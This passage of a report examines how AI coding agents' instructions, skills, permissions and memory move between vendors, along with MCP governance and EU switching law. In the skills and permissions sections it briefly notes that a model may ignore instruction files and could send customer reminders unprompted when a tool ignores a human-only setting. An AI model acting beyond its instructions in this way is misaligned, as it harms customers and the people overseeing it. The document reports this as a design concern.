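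Claude Code took longer to support AGENTS.md directly. In *Feature Request*, posted on GitHub, DylanLIiii complained that CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one product. Anthropic closed the request on 17 August 2026 and pointed to a workaround, a CLAUDE.md file with one line that imports AGENTS.md. That month Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, was still complaining of a "split-brain" problem in teams whose members use different tools, according to a note by Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short posts. Anthropic added direct support on 18 September.

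According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. Suppose the invoicing company keeps its team rules in AGENTS.md, and one developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md with a few private notes. Her Claude Code stops reading the team's rules, while her colleagues' copies still read them. She can change a setting so that Claude reads both files, but she has to know about the problem first.

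In the first release, Claude Code also didn't load AGENTS.md, and gave no warning, when telemetry (the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic) was turned off. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, showed this by putting an AGENTS.md containing a made-up password in an empty folder and asking Claude Code for the word. The feature depended on a switch on Anthropic's servers, which the program couldn't check with telemetry off. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.281, four releases after the feature first appeared.

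Tools that read the same file can still interpret it differently. Suppose the invoicing project's main AGENTS.md tells agents to store amounts in cents, and a second one in the "reports" folder tells them to use dollars. Under the format's own rule, the file closest to the work wins, so reports should use dollars. But Galstian (2026), in *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, a guide from the coding-tool company Augment, found that the tools handle this in at least three ways:

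- Codex and Claude Code put both files in front of the model, which has to settle the conflict itself. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick either of two contradictory instructions.
- Cascade, the agent in Windsurf, turns the second file into a rule for the "reports" folder, which is what the company wanted.
- The editor Zed ignores the second file, so its reports would show amounts a hundred times too large.

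*I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026) objects more broadly that coding and reviewing agents need different instructions, so a single project file can suit neither. It adds that a shared filename doesn't make tools interpret the contents in the same way. This is a good reason to keep role instructions out of the shared file, but it applies less to facts such as the test command, which are the same for every agent and make up most of the examples on the format's website.

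Wide adoption also doesn't show that the file improves an agent's work. A post on the Agentic AI Foundation's own blog notes that a format can spread because it is convenient or because everyone else uses it.

### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions for one job, such as preparing the month-end summary. The agent loads only the skill's name and short description at first, then the rest when a task needs it. Anthropic published the format, Agent Skills, as an open standard in December 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted it.

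A skill can fail to move because the new tool doesn't look in the folder where it is stored. In August 2026, Claude Code looked for skills in ".claude/skills", while the Agent Skills guide for toolmakers recommended that all products check ".agents/skills". Foma notes that the specification doesn't require that folder, so Claude Code still complied with it. A customer can fix the mismatch by copying the folder, but then has to keep both copies up to date.

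Products also add their own settings, which can matter more than the folder. Suppose the invoicing company has a skill that emails a reminder to every customer with an overdue bill. In Claude Code, the author can add a field, "disable-model-invocation", so that only a person can start the skill. Codex has an equivalent setting but keeps it in a separate file. A tool that doesn't recognise the Claude Code field would still load the skill, but its model could send the reminders unprompted.

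A plugin packages skills with tool connections and other add-ons so users can install them all at once. Agent Plugins is meant to let one package work in several products, but a package is portable only to the extent that its contents are. Putting the reminder skill in a plugin would not fix its problem.

### Permissions, history and memory

Instructions are easy to move partly because they are only advice. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context and may not follow it strictly. To guarantee that an agent never does something, a company has to write a rule in Claude Code's settings or a hook, which is a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it. If the invoicing company has a hook that stops the agent from issuing refunds above $500, it has to rebuild that control in the new product. An instruction file with the same limit could be moved in seconds,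 but the model might not follow it.

Claude Code's import command has the same gap. It copies another agent's instructions, MCP servers, commands and skills, but Anthropic's list of what it copies doesn't include permissions. It also copies the instructions only once, so a team that keeps using both tools has to repeat the import or let the two versions diverge.

Memory consists of notes the agent writes for itself. Claude Code saves four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions about the project, and where to find outside information. It stores them as ordinary text files on the user's computer, so anyone can read or copy them. But another company's agent won't look in that folder unless someone tells it to. The files also stay on one machine, so a team of ten may have ten separate sets of notes to collect.

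Anthropic stores the Claude apps' memory on its own servers. Since August 2026, users have been able to see, edit and delete each remembered item, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise customers, so a business that never turned it on has no stored memory to lose if it switches.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, argue that accumulated context is becoming a main source of lock-in. The more a customer uses an assistant, the more it knows, and the worse a new one seems by comparison. They call this a "context flywheel". They think MCP could help history and memory move between applications, if companies build it to do so. A related article published by O'Reilly proposes memory separate from any one application, guaranteed access to users' own data, and limits on what AI services may do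 with that data. This account of how lock-in could grow is plausible, but it doesn't include measurements of how much worse an assistant performs when it starts with no memory.

### The Interoperable Context letter

In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, published an open letter on these problems, Interoperable Context (2026, last updated 7 December). The companies commit to adopting and extending existing standards and to developing the missing ones together. They name MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as the foundations. They want a business to be able to change agents without recreating its instructions, skills and documents.

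The commitment has a large exception. The companies write that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one product, and that providers may need to protect information about their models and systems. The privacy argument is a good one, since an assistant's memory may include details of a user's health or a company's plans. But it only justifies asking users before moving their data, not preventing them from taking it elsewhere.

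The founders don't seem to agree on what should be portable and what may stay private. Notion's co-founder, Ivan Zhao, told Bloomberg that the company cares about skills, memories and plugins, and that "there's not a good way to make sure they are truly interoperable". Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable*, points out that Zhao includes memories among the things that should move, while the letter includes them among those that may stay private.

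Notion began the effort and approached Microsoft, according to *英伟达、微软、OpenAI 宣布结盟以推动AI智能体数据互通* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's story. Notion has a commercial interest in the effort because it stores its customers' documents and gains if every company's agents can use them. The exception suits OpenAI and Microsoft, whose assistants hold the histories and memories of many users. NVIDIA sells chips to most of the companies involved and loses little either way.

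The four companies have announced no new specification, timetable or governing body, and a company that wants to join sends an email. Anthropic and Google haven't signed, and neither had replied publicly by 8 December, a day after the news. Their absence is weak evidence of how portable their products are. Anthropic started two of the four standards in the letter, and Claude Code's memory files are easier to copy than the letter requires. But because Anthropic hasn't signed, it hasn't promised to keep them that way.

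### A bill for moving one agent

Nobody seems to have published a record of how long it took to move a working agent between providers, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the invoicing company needs 25 days of a developer's time at $800 a day.

| Work | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | $800 |
| Skills and plugins | 3 | $2,400 |
| Permissions and approval steps | 4 | $3,200 |
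| Memory and useful history | 2 | $1,600 |
| Adjusting prompts and testing again | 15 | $12,000 |
| Total | 25 | $20,000 |

If AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins all worked perfectly, they would save at most four days, or $3,200. Adjusting prompts for the new model costs the most. The company can easily move its test cases, since each is a sample request and the right answer, but the old scores apply only to the old model. With 300 cases and five runs of each, it has to check 1,500 new results before it can trust the new model.

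The balance would change for a company with hundreds of skills and simple prompts, and a company whose agent issues payments might spend most of its time on permissions. If moving costs $20,000, the current supplier could charge a customer making 2 million calls a year up to 1 cent more per call for a year before the customer would save money by leaving.

### Subscriptions that work in only one company's tools

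A customer whose files are fully portable may still be unable to use its subscription after moving an agent. AI companies charge for their models either by the amount of text processed through an API or by a flat monthly fee that covers the company's own apps. The flat fee is usually much cheaper for heavy users.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked other companies' coding tools, including the open-source OpenCode, from running on Claude subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that some tools had been posing as Claude Code and that their unusual traffic made faults hard to diagnose. In April Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and similar tools, although customers could still pay separately to use them with Claude. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic hadn't built its subscriptions for the way such tools use its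 models.

Anthropic then applied a similar limit to its own automation tools. From 15 June, programs built with its Agent SDK and scripts that run Claude Code unattended were to draw on a separate credit instead of the subscription's normal allowance, according to a May summary of its documentation by Claude Code Digest (2026). This supports the company's explanation that it was concerned about the cost of automated use, since a company that wanted only to shut out rivals would have had no reason to restrict its own tools.

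The effect on customers is the same whatever the motive. Suppose a developer pays $100 a month for a subscription and uses Claude for work that would cost $600 at API prices. If she moves to a rival's coding tool and keeps Claude as the model, her bill rises by $500 a month, even if all her instructions and skills transfer. Standards can't reduce that cost, because it comes from the difference between subscription and API prices. She can avoid it by switching models too, but then she has to adjust her prompts.

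In January, OpenAI let OpenCode users sign in with their ChatGPT subscriptions, which won it some goodwill that Anthropic lost. In February, Google restricted subscribers who had connected its Antigravity coding product to OpenClaw, and it also mentioned the strain on its service. Any provider can change such rules at any time, so choosing a tool because of its current terms is risky.

### How often customers switch

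The most detailed public evidence on switching comes from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used its data to study new model releases. Customers took up new models quickly, and usage settled within weeks. Some releases mostly took customers from competing models, while others mostly brought in new use. Many applications used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for providers to keep some power over prices despite rapid progress.

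*State of AI*, a larger study published in December 2025 by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered more than 100 trillion tokens. Most groups of new users left a model quickly, but a few stayed. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later. *State of AI* suggests that these users had found the first model able to do their particular job and saw little reason to look further. Both publishers have an interest in showing a lively market of many models, because OpenRouter earns money from such a market and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenRouter.

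Marketplace customers don't represent other customers well. They have one account and one request format for all the models, so they can often switch by changing the model's name in their code. Many of them chose a marketplace for that freedom. Companies with large contracts usually buy directly from a provider or through a cloud service, and customers who rely on a hosted agent loop or stored conversations aren't in the data. A customer that leaves OpenRouter to buy the same model directly also looks the same in the data as one that has stopped using the model.

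Surveys of companies suggest much less movement. In July 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reported that, among about 150 technical leaders at companies that build with AI, 11% had switched providers over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. So only about one in seven of those that changed models also changed providers. The sample is small, and 11% of it is only about 17 companies. Menlo is also a major investor in Anthropic, which the report ranked first among providers to businesses.

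Using several providers is much more common than leaving one. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. If a company cut its main provider's share of its calls from 90% to 40% over a year and moved those calls to another provider it already used, it could still truthfully say it hadn't switched providers.

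All these surveys are from 2025, before hosted agent services such as Claude Managed Agents. They also don't show whether customers stayed because they were satisfied or because they were trapped. Researchers could find out by asking companies whether they had wanted to leave in the past year, and what stopped those that wanted to leave but stayed.

### Why customers may stay when a rival is better

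Customers have had strong reasons to switch. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The top-ranked model also changes quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, soon replaced it. Most customers couldn't have switched to Carbon while it was first, because Google had opened it only to selected users.

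Such rapid changes can make a complete move less attractive. Suppose the invoicing company spends $100,000 a year on its current model, and an equally good rival costs 30% less. Moving would save $2,500 a month, so recovering the $20,000 cost of moving would take eight months. If the current provider matches the price after three months, the company would have saved only $7,500 by moving. It would do better to stay, or to send only new work to the rival. Switching can therefore be rare even when competition is fierce, as long as the current supplier does catch up.

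Customers who stay with one provider still have to change models. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, Anthropic scheduled three models for retirement in autumn 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Opus 4.5 was exactly a year old on its retirement date. A company that had built its agent on Opus 4.5 had to upgrade by that date, and changing supplier costs least during an upgrade.

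## Who controls the AI protocols, and what do public authorities require?

Eight engineers at five companies decide what goes into MCP, and the two who can veto the others' decisions both work for Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted MCP since December 2025, has no vote on the protocol's content. EU law gives customers of hosted services some rights when they leave, but it doesn't require any company to support MCP.

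### How a change gets into MCP

MCP has no field for sample tool calls. To propose one, the invoicing company would submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a numbered document modelled on those used for Python and Rust. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs in July 2025.

1. The company takes its idea to a working group. The group's lead can close a proposal that doesn't fit the project's roadmap, but has to give written reasons, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers.
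2. The author writes the SEP and finds a sponsor among the maintainers, who helps prepare it for a decision.
3. The core maintainers, who steer the specification, discuss the proposal and vote on it. They meet every two weeks. Either of the two lead maintainers can veto the result.
4. The accepted text goes into the draft of the next specification. Release managers set the dates after which the draft is frozen, and any change after the final freeze needs the core maintainers' approval.

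An engineer at the invoicing company could in principle gain a vote, but it would take at least 14 months. Model Context Protocol's published contributor ladder requires at least two months of regular work to become a Member, six more to become a Maintainer and another six to be considered for core maintainer, a role filled only by invitation. The ladder does not extend to lead maintainer. The two leads hold the role for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor.

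Some of these rules limit any one employer's influence. For example, a core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group can't work for the same organisation as anyone involved in it. But the rules don't cap how many core maintainers one company may employ.

### The maintainers, by employer

The Model Context Protocol governance page lists the maintainers but not their employers. The table adds the employers and counts lead and core maintainers together. The figures for December 2025 are derived from later announcements of who joined and left.

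| Employer | At the donation, December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5, including both leads | 4, including both leads |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

When Anthropic donated MCP, its leads were its two creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. Spahr-Summers has since stepped down, and Den Delimarsky has replaced him. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft at the time of the donation but did not officially represent anyone. His move to Anthropic in January 2026, reported in AI Engineer's *Den Delimarsky*, gave the company a core maintainer, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced his promotion to lead that April.

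Maintainers belong to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project as individuals, so no company has a reserved seat and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. The project's original governance proposal included this rule so that decisions would put the protocol ahead of corporate interests. In GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, Nick Cooper, the core maintainer from OpenAI, said, "I don't meet with Anthropic, I meet with David." Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has a stake in MCP's reputation for neutrality.

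In practice, the large companies have kept their places. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) named Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft as a core maintainer the month Delimarsky left Microsoft. Google's Che Liu and Amazon's Nick Aldridge have stepped down during the year, but Kurtis Van Gent of Google and Clare Liguori of Amazon had already joined. No rule required this, and it may only mean that the companies that use MCP most have the most engineers who know it well. Still, the result looks a lot like one informal seat each for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and none for a company that only makes tools.

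Anthropic's employees made up five of the nine maintainers at the time of the donation and now make up four of eight. If the maintainers decide by simple majority and everyone votes, Anthropic's employees could once pass a proposal on their own. Now they can block one together but need at least one outside vote to pass it. The engineers from the other four companies, voting together, are in the same position.

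These vote counts matter less because the leads can overrule any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. They are expected to explain their reasoning in public, so a veto that protected Anthropic would at least be visible. Only a lead can propose a change to the governance rules. Under the procedure in Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, and on the current governance page, two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it. With eight voters that means six, so at least two have to come from outside Anthropic. The other maintainers therefore can't remove the leads' veto without a lead's cooperation, even if all of them agree.

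### What the foundation controls

Anthropic's donation to the foundation covered only the MCP specification, its licensing terms and the trademark, according to *MCP Foundation 2026*, an analysis by the MCP server directory mcp.directory. Claude, Anthropic's own servers and everyone else's MCP products stayed with their owners.

The legal home of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now LF Projects, a company the Linux Foundation set up to hold such projects. LF Projects controls the use of the protocol's name and has to approve changes to the governance rules. The specification and code are under an open licence, Apache 2.0, and contributors keep the copyright in what they write. Companies unhappy with the maintainers could therefore copy the specification and develop it separately, but whether they could call the result MCP would depend on LF Projects' trademark policy. In OpenUK's *Fireside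 Chat*, an interview with a British open-source organisation, Soria Parra gave trademark and licence risk as reasons for the donation. Rivals had already adopted MCP before the donation, which removed Anthropic's power to change the terms on them later.

The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, strategic investments, new members and new projects. But individual projects "maintain full autonomy over their technical direction", according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The foundation also runs events such as the MCP developer summits.

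Companies buy their influence over the foundation through membership fees. The most expensive level, platinum, costs $350,000, or $370,000 for a company that doesn't already belong to the Linux Foundation. There were only eight places, and all have gone. The Agentic AI Foundation lists what a platinum member receives:

- a guaranteed seat on the governing board
- the right to nominate people for officer posts and committees
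- direct input on strategy, policy and the approval of new projects
- prominent placement on the website and at events, with an invitation to give a keynote at some of them

Platinum members also hold all the seats on the technical committee, which reviews projects that want to join the foundation. They chair its first seven working groups, on subjects such as security and agentic commerce. Eight platinum members paying $350,000 each would bring in $2.8 million. A gold member pays $200,000 and can nominate a candidate for a shared seat on the board. Smaller companies pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size and whether they already belong to the Linux Foundation.

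Anthropic has much less weight on the Agentic AI Foundation's board than among the MCP maintainers. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people, one of them from Anthropic. The chair works for Amazon and the treasurer for Google. Cooper is the only board member who is also an MCP core maintainer.

Funding the foundation does not give a company a vote on the protocol. Bloomberg, Block and Cloudflare are platinum members, and none of them employs a lead or core maintainer. But all eight lead and core maintainers work for the other five platinum members, so the foundation's funders and MCP's maintainers come largely from the same companies. The funding probably didn't cause this overlap, since four of those five companies already had a maintainer before the foundation existed, and the fifth is Anthropic, which created MCP.

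When Google's A2A protocol moved to the Linux Foundation, its initial rules gave one seat each on the technical steering committee to Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Google, which created the protocol, had one vote in eight and nothing like the MCP leads' lifetime veto. Engineers couldn't earn a seat through their standing in the project, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had one. Compared with MCP's arrangement, A2A's leaves less power with the originator and more with the large companies that were there at the start.

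### New limits on sudden changes

MCP used to change with little warning. In March 2025 the maintainers added batching, which let a program send several messages at once, and 84 days later, in June, they removed it from the specification. Other features carried labels such as "deprecated" or "soft-deprecated" for a long time with no removal date, so developers could not plan for the change.

Delimarsky (2026) proposed a fixed procedure, SEP-2596, in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* in April. The July 2026 release introduced a formal deprecation policy. SEP-2596 gives every function of the core protocol one of three states: active, deprecated or removed. Deprecating a function requires a separate SEP, which must show that the function has been replaced, that it creates a risk nobody can fix in place, or that almost nobody uses it. This separate SEP must also explain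 what developers should use instead.

The function then stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. The core maintainers can shorten this period to no less than ninety days if there is an active security risk. They may also leave a deprecated function in place for much longer, because removal is never automatic. If the invoicing company's server depends on a function deprecated in the March 2027 release, the company can count on it until at least March 2028, unless a security risk shortens the period.

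The policy makes it harder for one company to alter the protocol suddenly in its own favour, but it has gaps. The maintainers have no shared data on how widely developers use each function, so the test for low use relies on reports from the SDKs' maintainers, many of whom may see only their own library's users. Developers who rarely update could also miss the warning if their SDK supports only the newest version, because they could go straight from a release before the deprecation to one after the removal. Delimarsky listed both problems as open questions. The leads can still veto every step, and Delimarsky, who is now a lead, wrote and sponsored the proposal.

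The policy also covers only the protocol, not products that use it. Microsoft therefore didn't need a SEP or a year's notice when it moved VS Code users to a runtime without support for MCP's prompt templates.

The other important change is the extensions track, which lets a company propose an addition without persuading everyone to put it in the core. The July release gave the track a formal framework, based on a proposal by Peter Alexander, a core maintainer at Anthropic. An extension can still begin as one company's product feature, as MCP Apps did with ChatGPT, but rivals can now read the draft and ask for changes before it becomes official.

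The maintainers have also started to delegate. Working group leads now sort the proposals in their area, and release managers run the calendar. Release managers need the support of more than half of the core maintainers. The 2026 roadmap included a plan to let experienced working groups accept some proposals without a full review by the core maintainers. Delegation spreads the work beyond the eight core maintainers, but they still accept or reject changes to the specification and can overrule a working group.

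### Does the best product win, or the best-placed one?

The Linux Foundation's Jim Zemlin accepts that one company's software could become the default for an open standard because it ships fastest or attracts the most users. He told the technology news site TechCrunch that this isn't necessarily bad, citing Kubernetes, whose success he attributed to "merit and not vendor control".

The essay in Asimov's Addendum quotes Zemlin and responds that "ownership often matters less than adoption". It welcomes the donation but raises concerns about hosting, access to models and the applications people use, over which a foundation has no authority.

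Zemlin and his critics mostly agree about the facts, but he is describing how a product wins, while they are describing what the winner can do afterwards. "Merit" is also hard to separate from the provider's position. If a provider's built-in search is faster because it runs in the same data centre as the model, customers who choose it get the better product, but also one that no outside toolmaker can match from a distance.

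The maintainer count partly supports each view. Engineers from four of Anthropic's competitors vote on the protocol, which is evidence against simple vendor control. But Anthropic employees hold both vetoes, so the protocol's neutrality depends partly on their restraint. Kubernetes has a stronger protection, because it limits any one company to two of the seven seats on its steering committee, whereas Anthropic employs four of MCP's eight maintainers. With a similar limit, MCP would lose some experienced people, but Zemlin's comparison would be more convincing.

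The maintainers deprecated sampling, a function that Anthropic had put in the first version of MCP and whose newer rules closely followed Claude's API. Van Gent, who works for Google, proposed the change. Both lead maintainers worked for Anthropic when he filed the proposal, and either could have stopped it. If Anthropic had been using its position to protect its own conventions, this would have been an obvious proposal to block.

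It is a weak test of the critics' argument, though, because Anthropic had little to lose. Like Google and OpenAI, it sells the API access that developers now have to use instead. A better test would be a proposal that Anthropic opposed and its rivals supported because it helped customers leave Claude, such as a shared format for an assistant's memory. How the leads handled that dispute would be much better evidence of whether the veto matters.

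Several of the features that may affect lock-in most were never put to a vote. Anthropic released tool search in its own API, and OpenAI added the file library to ChatGPT, without asking any MCP maintainer. Anthropic has also bought Stainless, which makes SDKs, and presented the purchase as a way to improve its Claude platform and the connections between agents and other software. No foundation rule covers such a purchase, and no one has measured whether it will affect support for other companies' models. The critics have the stronger argument here, because counting maintainers misses the influence companies have outside the maintainer process.

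Governance still matters. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, argue in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that products work together only if there are lasting procedures for versions, tests and changes, as well as agreed message formats. Without the twelve-month rule, for instance, a provider with staff among the maintainers could prepare for a removal while outside developers were still learning of it.

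Neutral control of MCP also doesn't extend to the protocols around it. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) quotes David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who called the many new protocols a "land grab". One of them, Agentic Resource Discovery, appeared in summer 2026 and sets out how agents find tools and services. It was written by people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find easily, or find at all. The invoicing company could have a fully portable MCP server that few agents find.

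### What EU law requires

The EU's Data Act is the law that bears most directly on switching. Its main rules have applied since 12 September 2025, and they protect customers in the EU wherever the provider is based. The chapter on switching covers "data processing services", which roughly means on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources. It gives providers four main duties:

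- Notice: a customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, the provider has to explain why and can take up to seven months.
- Charges: until 12 January 2027 a provider may charge for switching, but only what the switch costs it. After that date it can charge nothing.
- Data: the customer can take its inputs and outputs, along with related data that its use of the service generated. Providers can hold back their own trade secrets and intellectual property.
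- Interfaces: providers of software and development platforms have to offer open interfaces, free of charge, to customers and to the companies they are moving to. Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on the new service.

The definition doesn't mention AI models. It clearly covers a hosted agent service that stores a customer's files and runs code on the customer's behalf. An API that only returns a model's reply is a less certain fit, since the customer buys text and doesn't configure any computing resources, though the API resembles other software sold over the internet. A model a company downloads and runs on its own computers falls outside these rules.

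Suppose the invoicing company, based in Ireland, runs its agent on a hosted service and gives two months' notice on 1 March 2027. The provider should finish the move by 31 May and can't charge for it. The company should be able to take its stored conversations, and probably the memory its agent has built up. This right goes beyond the Interoperable Context letter, in which OpenAI, Microsoft and the other signatories said that histories and memories might stay within one product. The provider could still argue that the model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret.

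The ban on charges covers only what the old provider bills for the move, not the customer's own work, which made up the whole $20,000 in the illustrative bill for moving an agent. Adjusting prompts and retesting accounted for $12,000 of that, which a right to export data wouldn't reduce. The duty to offer open interfaces also doesn't require providers to use MCP. The Act lets the Commission approve common standards that services must then support, but it doesn't name any AI protocol.

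In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would exempt smaller providers and providers of custom-made services from most of the switching duties for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, except contracts for basic infrastructure. The limits on switching charges would still apply. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. As drafted, it would give little relief to a large AI company that sells the same service to everyone.

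The Digital Markets Act applies only to very large platforms that the Commission has named as "gatekeepers". Google is one, partly because of Android. The Act requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the same phone features that its own services use. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this requirement means for AI, so that rival assistants could use the Android features available to Google's Gemini. It opened a second set of proceedings on sharing Google's search data, including whether makers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it.

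The Commission gave itself six months for both, until 27 July 2026. Such proceedings spell out a company's duties without accusing it of breaking the law, unlike the 2018 Android case, which ended in a fine. A gatekeeper that fails to comply can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The case covers the layer that Asimov's Addendum raises concerns about. An assistant that supports all of MCP is still at a disadvantage on a phone if only Gemini can respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps. But the duty applies only to Google. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't gatekeepers when the Commission opened the case, so the Act gave toolmakers no equivalent right of access to Claude or ChatGPT.

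### Voluntary standards in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The work is voluntary. NIST writes guidance and helps industry agree on standards, but it doesn't license AI companies or fine them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative, which supports standards that industry develops, encourages open-source protocols, and includes research on the security and identity of agents.

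The early work concentrated on security. NIST took comments until 9 March 2026 on threats to agents, and until 2 April on how organisations should identify their agents and control what they may do. In the second consultation, it listed MCP among the standards it might draw on. No shared format for an agent's permissions is in wide use, so if this work leads to one, it would remove one obstacle to moving agents between products.

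Buyers can make a voluntary standard binding on suppliers by writing it into contracts. If a government department or a bank requires its suppliers to follow NIST's guidance, a provider that ignores it loses the sale. Large buyers could require portability in the same way, without waiting for a law. They would need to specify what a supplier has to prove, because "supports MCP" can describe both a host with every optional function and one that only calls tools.

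## What tests would show that a standard is portable?

To check a vendor's claim to "support MCP," a buyer needs a test that the product can fail. Most published definitions of an open standard don't supply one. They mainly cover who may help write the standard and who may use it, with little on whether a customer can replace one company's product with another's.

### Four definitions of openness

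The World Trade Organization agreed on six principles for international standards in 2000. Weiss (2016) lists them as openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence (not duplicating other bodies' work), and the development dimension (helping poorer countries take part). Weiss stresses that the process behind a standard matters, not the name of the body that developed it. On that view, a protocol like MCP could qualify as an international standard without coming from an official standards body.

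Five internet and engineering organisations, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), published the OpenStand principles in 2012. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has five criteria meant to ensure that anyone can implement a standard in open-source code. Ken Krechmer, who writes about standards, lists ten rights that an open standard should give people.

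The table sorts these criteria into three groups. Process criteria cover how people write and change a standard. Rights criteria cover who may read and implement it, and on what terms. Use criteria cover what happens once products follow it.

| Definition | Process | Rights | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Openness; transparency; impartiality and consensus; coherence; development dimension | None | Relevance and effectiveness |
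| OpenStand | Cooperation between standards bodies; fair procedure | Availability | Technical merit and competition; voluntary adoption |
| Open Source Initiative | None | No secret details; free availability; free patents; no licence agreement; no closed dependencies | None |
| Krechmer | Open meeting; consensus; due process; open change | Open patents; open documents | One world; open interface; open use; ongoing support |
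| Number of criteria | 11 | 8 | 7 |

Nineteen of the 26 criteria concern process or rights. Some could arguably be classified differently, but moving two or three would still leave most of them in those groups. The criteria about use are also vague. OpenStand's principles include supporting competition, for instance, but provide no way to measure whether a standard does.

The Network Centric Operations Industry Consortium, a group of defence and technology companies, came closer to defining portability. Under its definition, a customer should be able to replace one vendor's system with another's with minimal effort and no major interruption. The definition gives no figure for "minimal", so any vendor could claim to comply.

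MCP does well on process and rights. Its specification is public, its licence is open, and anyone can bring a proposal to a working group. The main exception is OpenStand's rule that no one party should dominate, which fits badly with a veto held by two Anthropic employees. None of these judgments requires connecting a server to a host.

### The IETF's rule about working products

The IETF writes many of the standards that the internet runs on, and it judges them partly by use. Its 1996 procedure, RFC 2026, had three grades: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Standard. A specification needed a report showing that at least two implementations from different code bases worked together to become a Draft Standard, and widespread use to become a Standard.

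Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, merged the top two grades into one, called Internet Standard. A specification now has to meet four criteria:

- At least two independent implementations work together, and people use them widely and successfully.
- The specification has no known errors that would stop a new product from working with existing ones.
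- It has no unused features that make it much harder to implement.
- If implementing it requires patented technology, at least two companies have separately obtained and used a licence.

Even the patent criterion depends on use, so a promise to grant licences isn't enough. The criterion on unused features would have counted against MCP's sampling function, which was hard to build and had support from few hosts.

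Independent implementations matter because two products built on the same library can agree with each other and both be wrong. *MCPGuard* reports that the Python SDK accepted a cost rating outside the permitted range, so two products using it would exchange the invalid rating without trouble. A third product that followed the written rule would reject the rating, and its customers might think that product was at fault.

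The 2011 change also removed the requirement for a formal interoperability report, on the grounds that wide deployment is sufficient proof. That reasoning is weaker for MCP because many of its applications share a few official SDKs. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a June 2026 draft replacement for both IETF procedures. Under the draft, an Internet Standard should still have multiple independent implementations that work together.

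### Seven tests of use

Meeting the IETF's rule shows that a specification is clear enough for two groups to implement, but not that a customer can afford to leave a supplier. The seven tests in this table go further. The pass marks are judgment calls, and setting them before anyone sees the results matters most.

| Test | What to measure | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Independent implementations | Core functions that work between clients and servers that share no SDK | All of them |
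| Conformance suite | Share of the specification's rules, including those for optional features, that have a test | 90% |
| Features in every host | Share of server features that work in all the major hosts | 80% |
| Originator's lead | Originator's pass rate minus its rivals' average | Under 10 points |
| Official examples | Tutorials with instructions for at least three providers' products | All of them |
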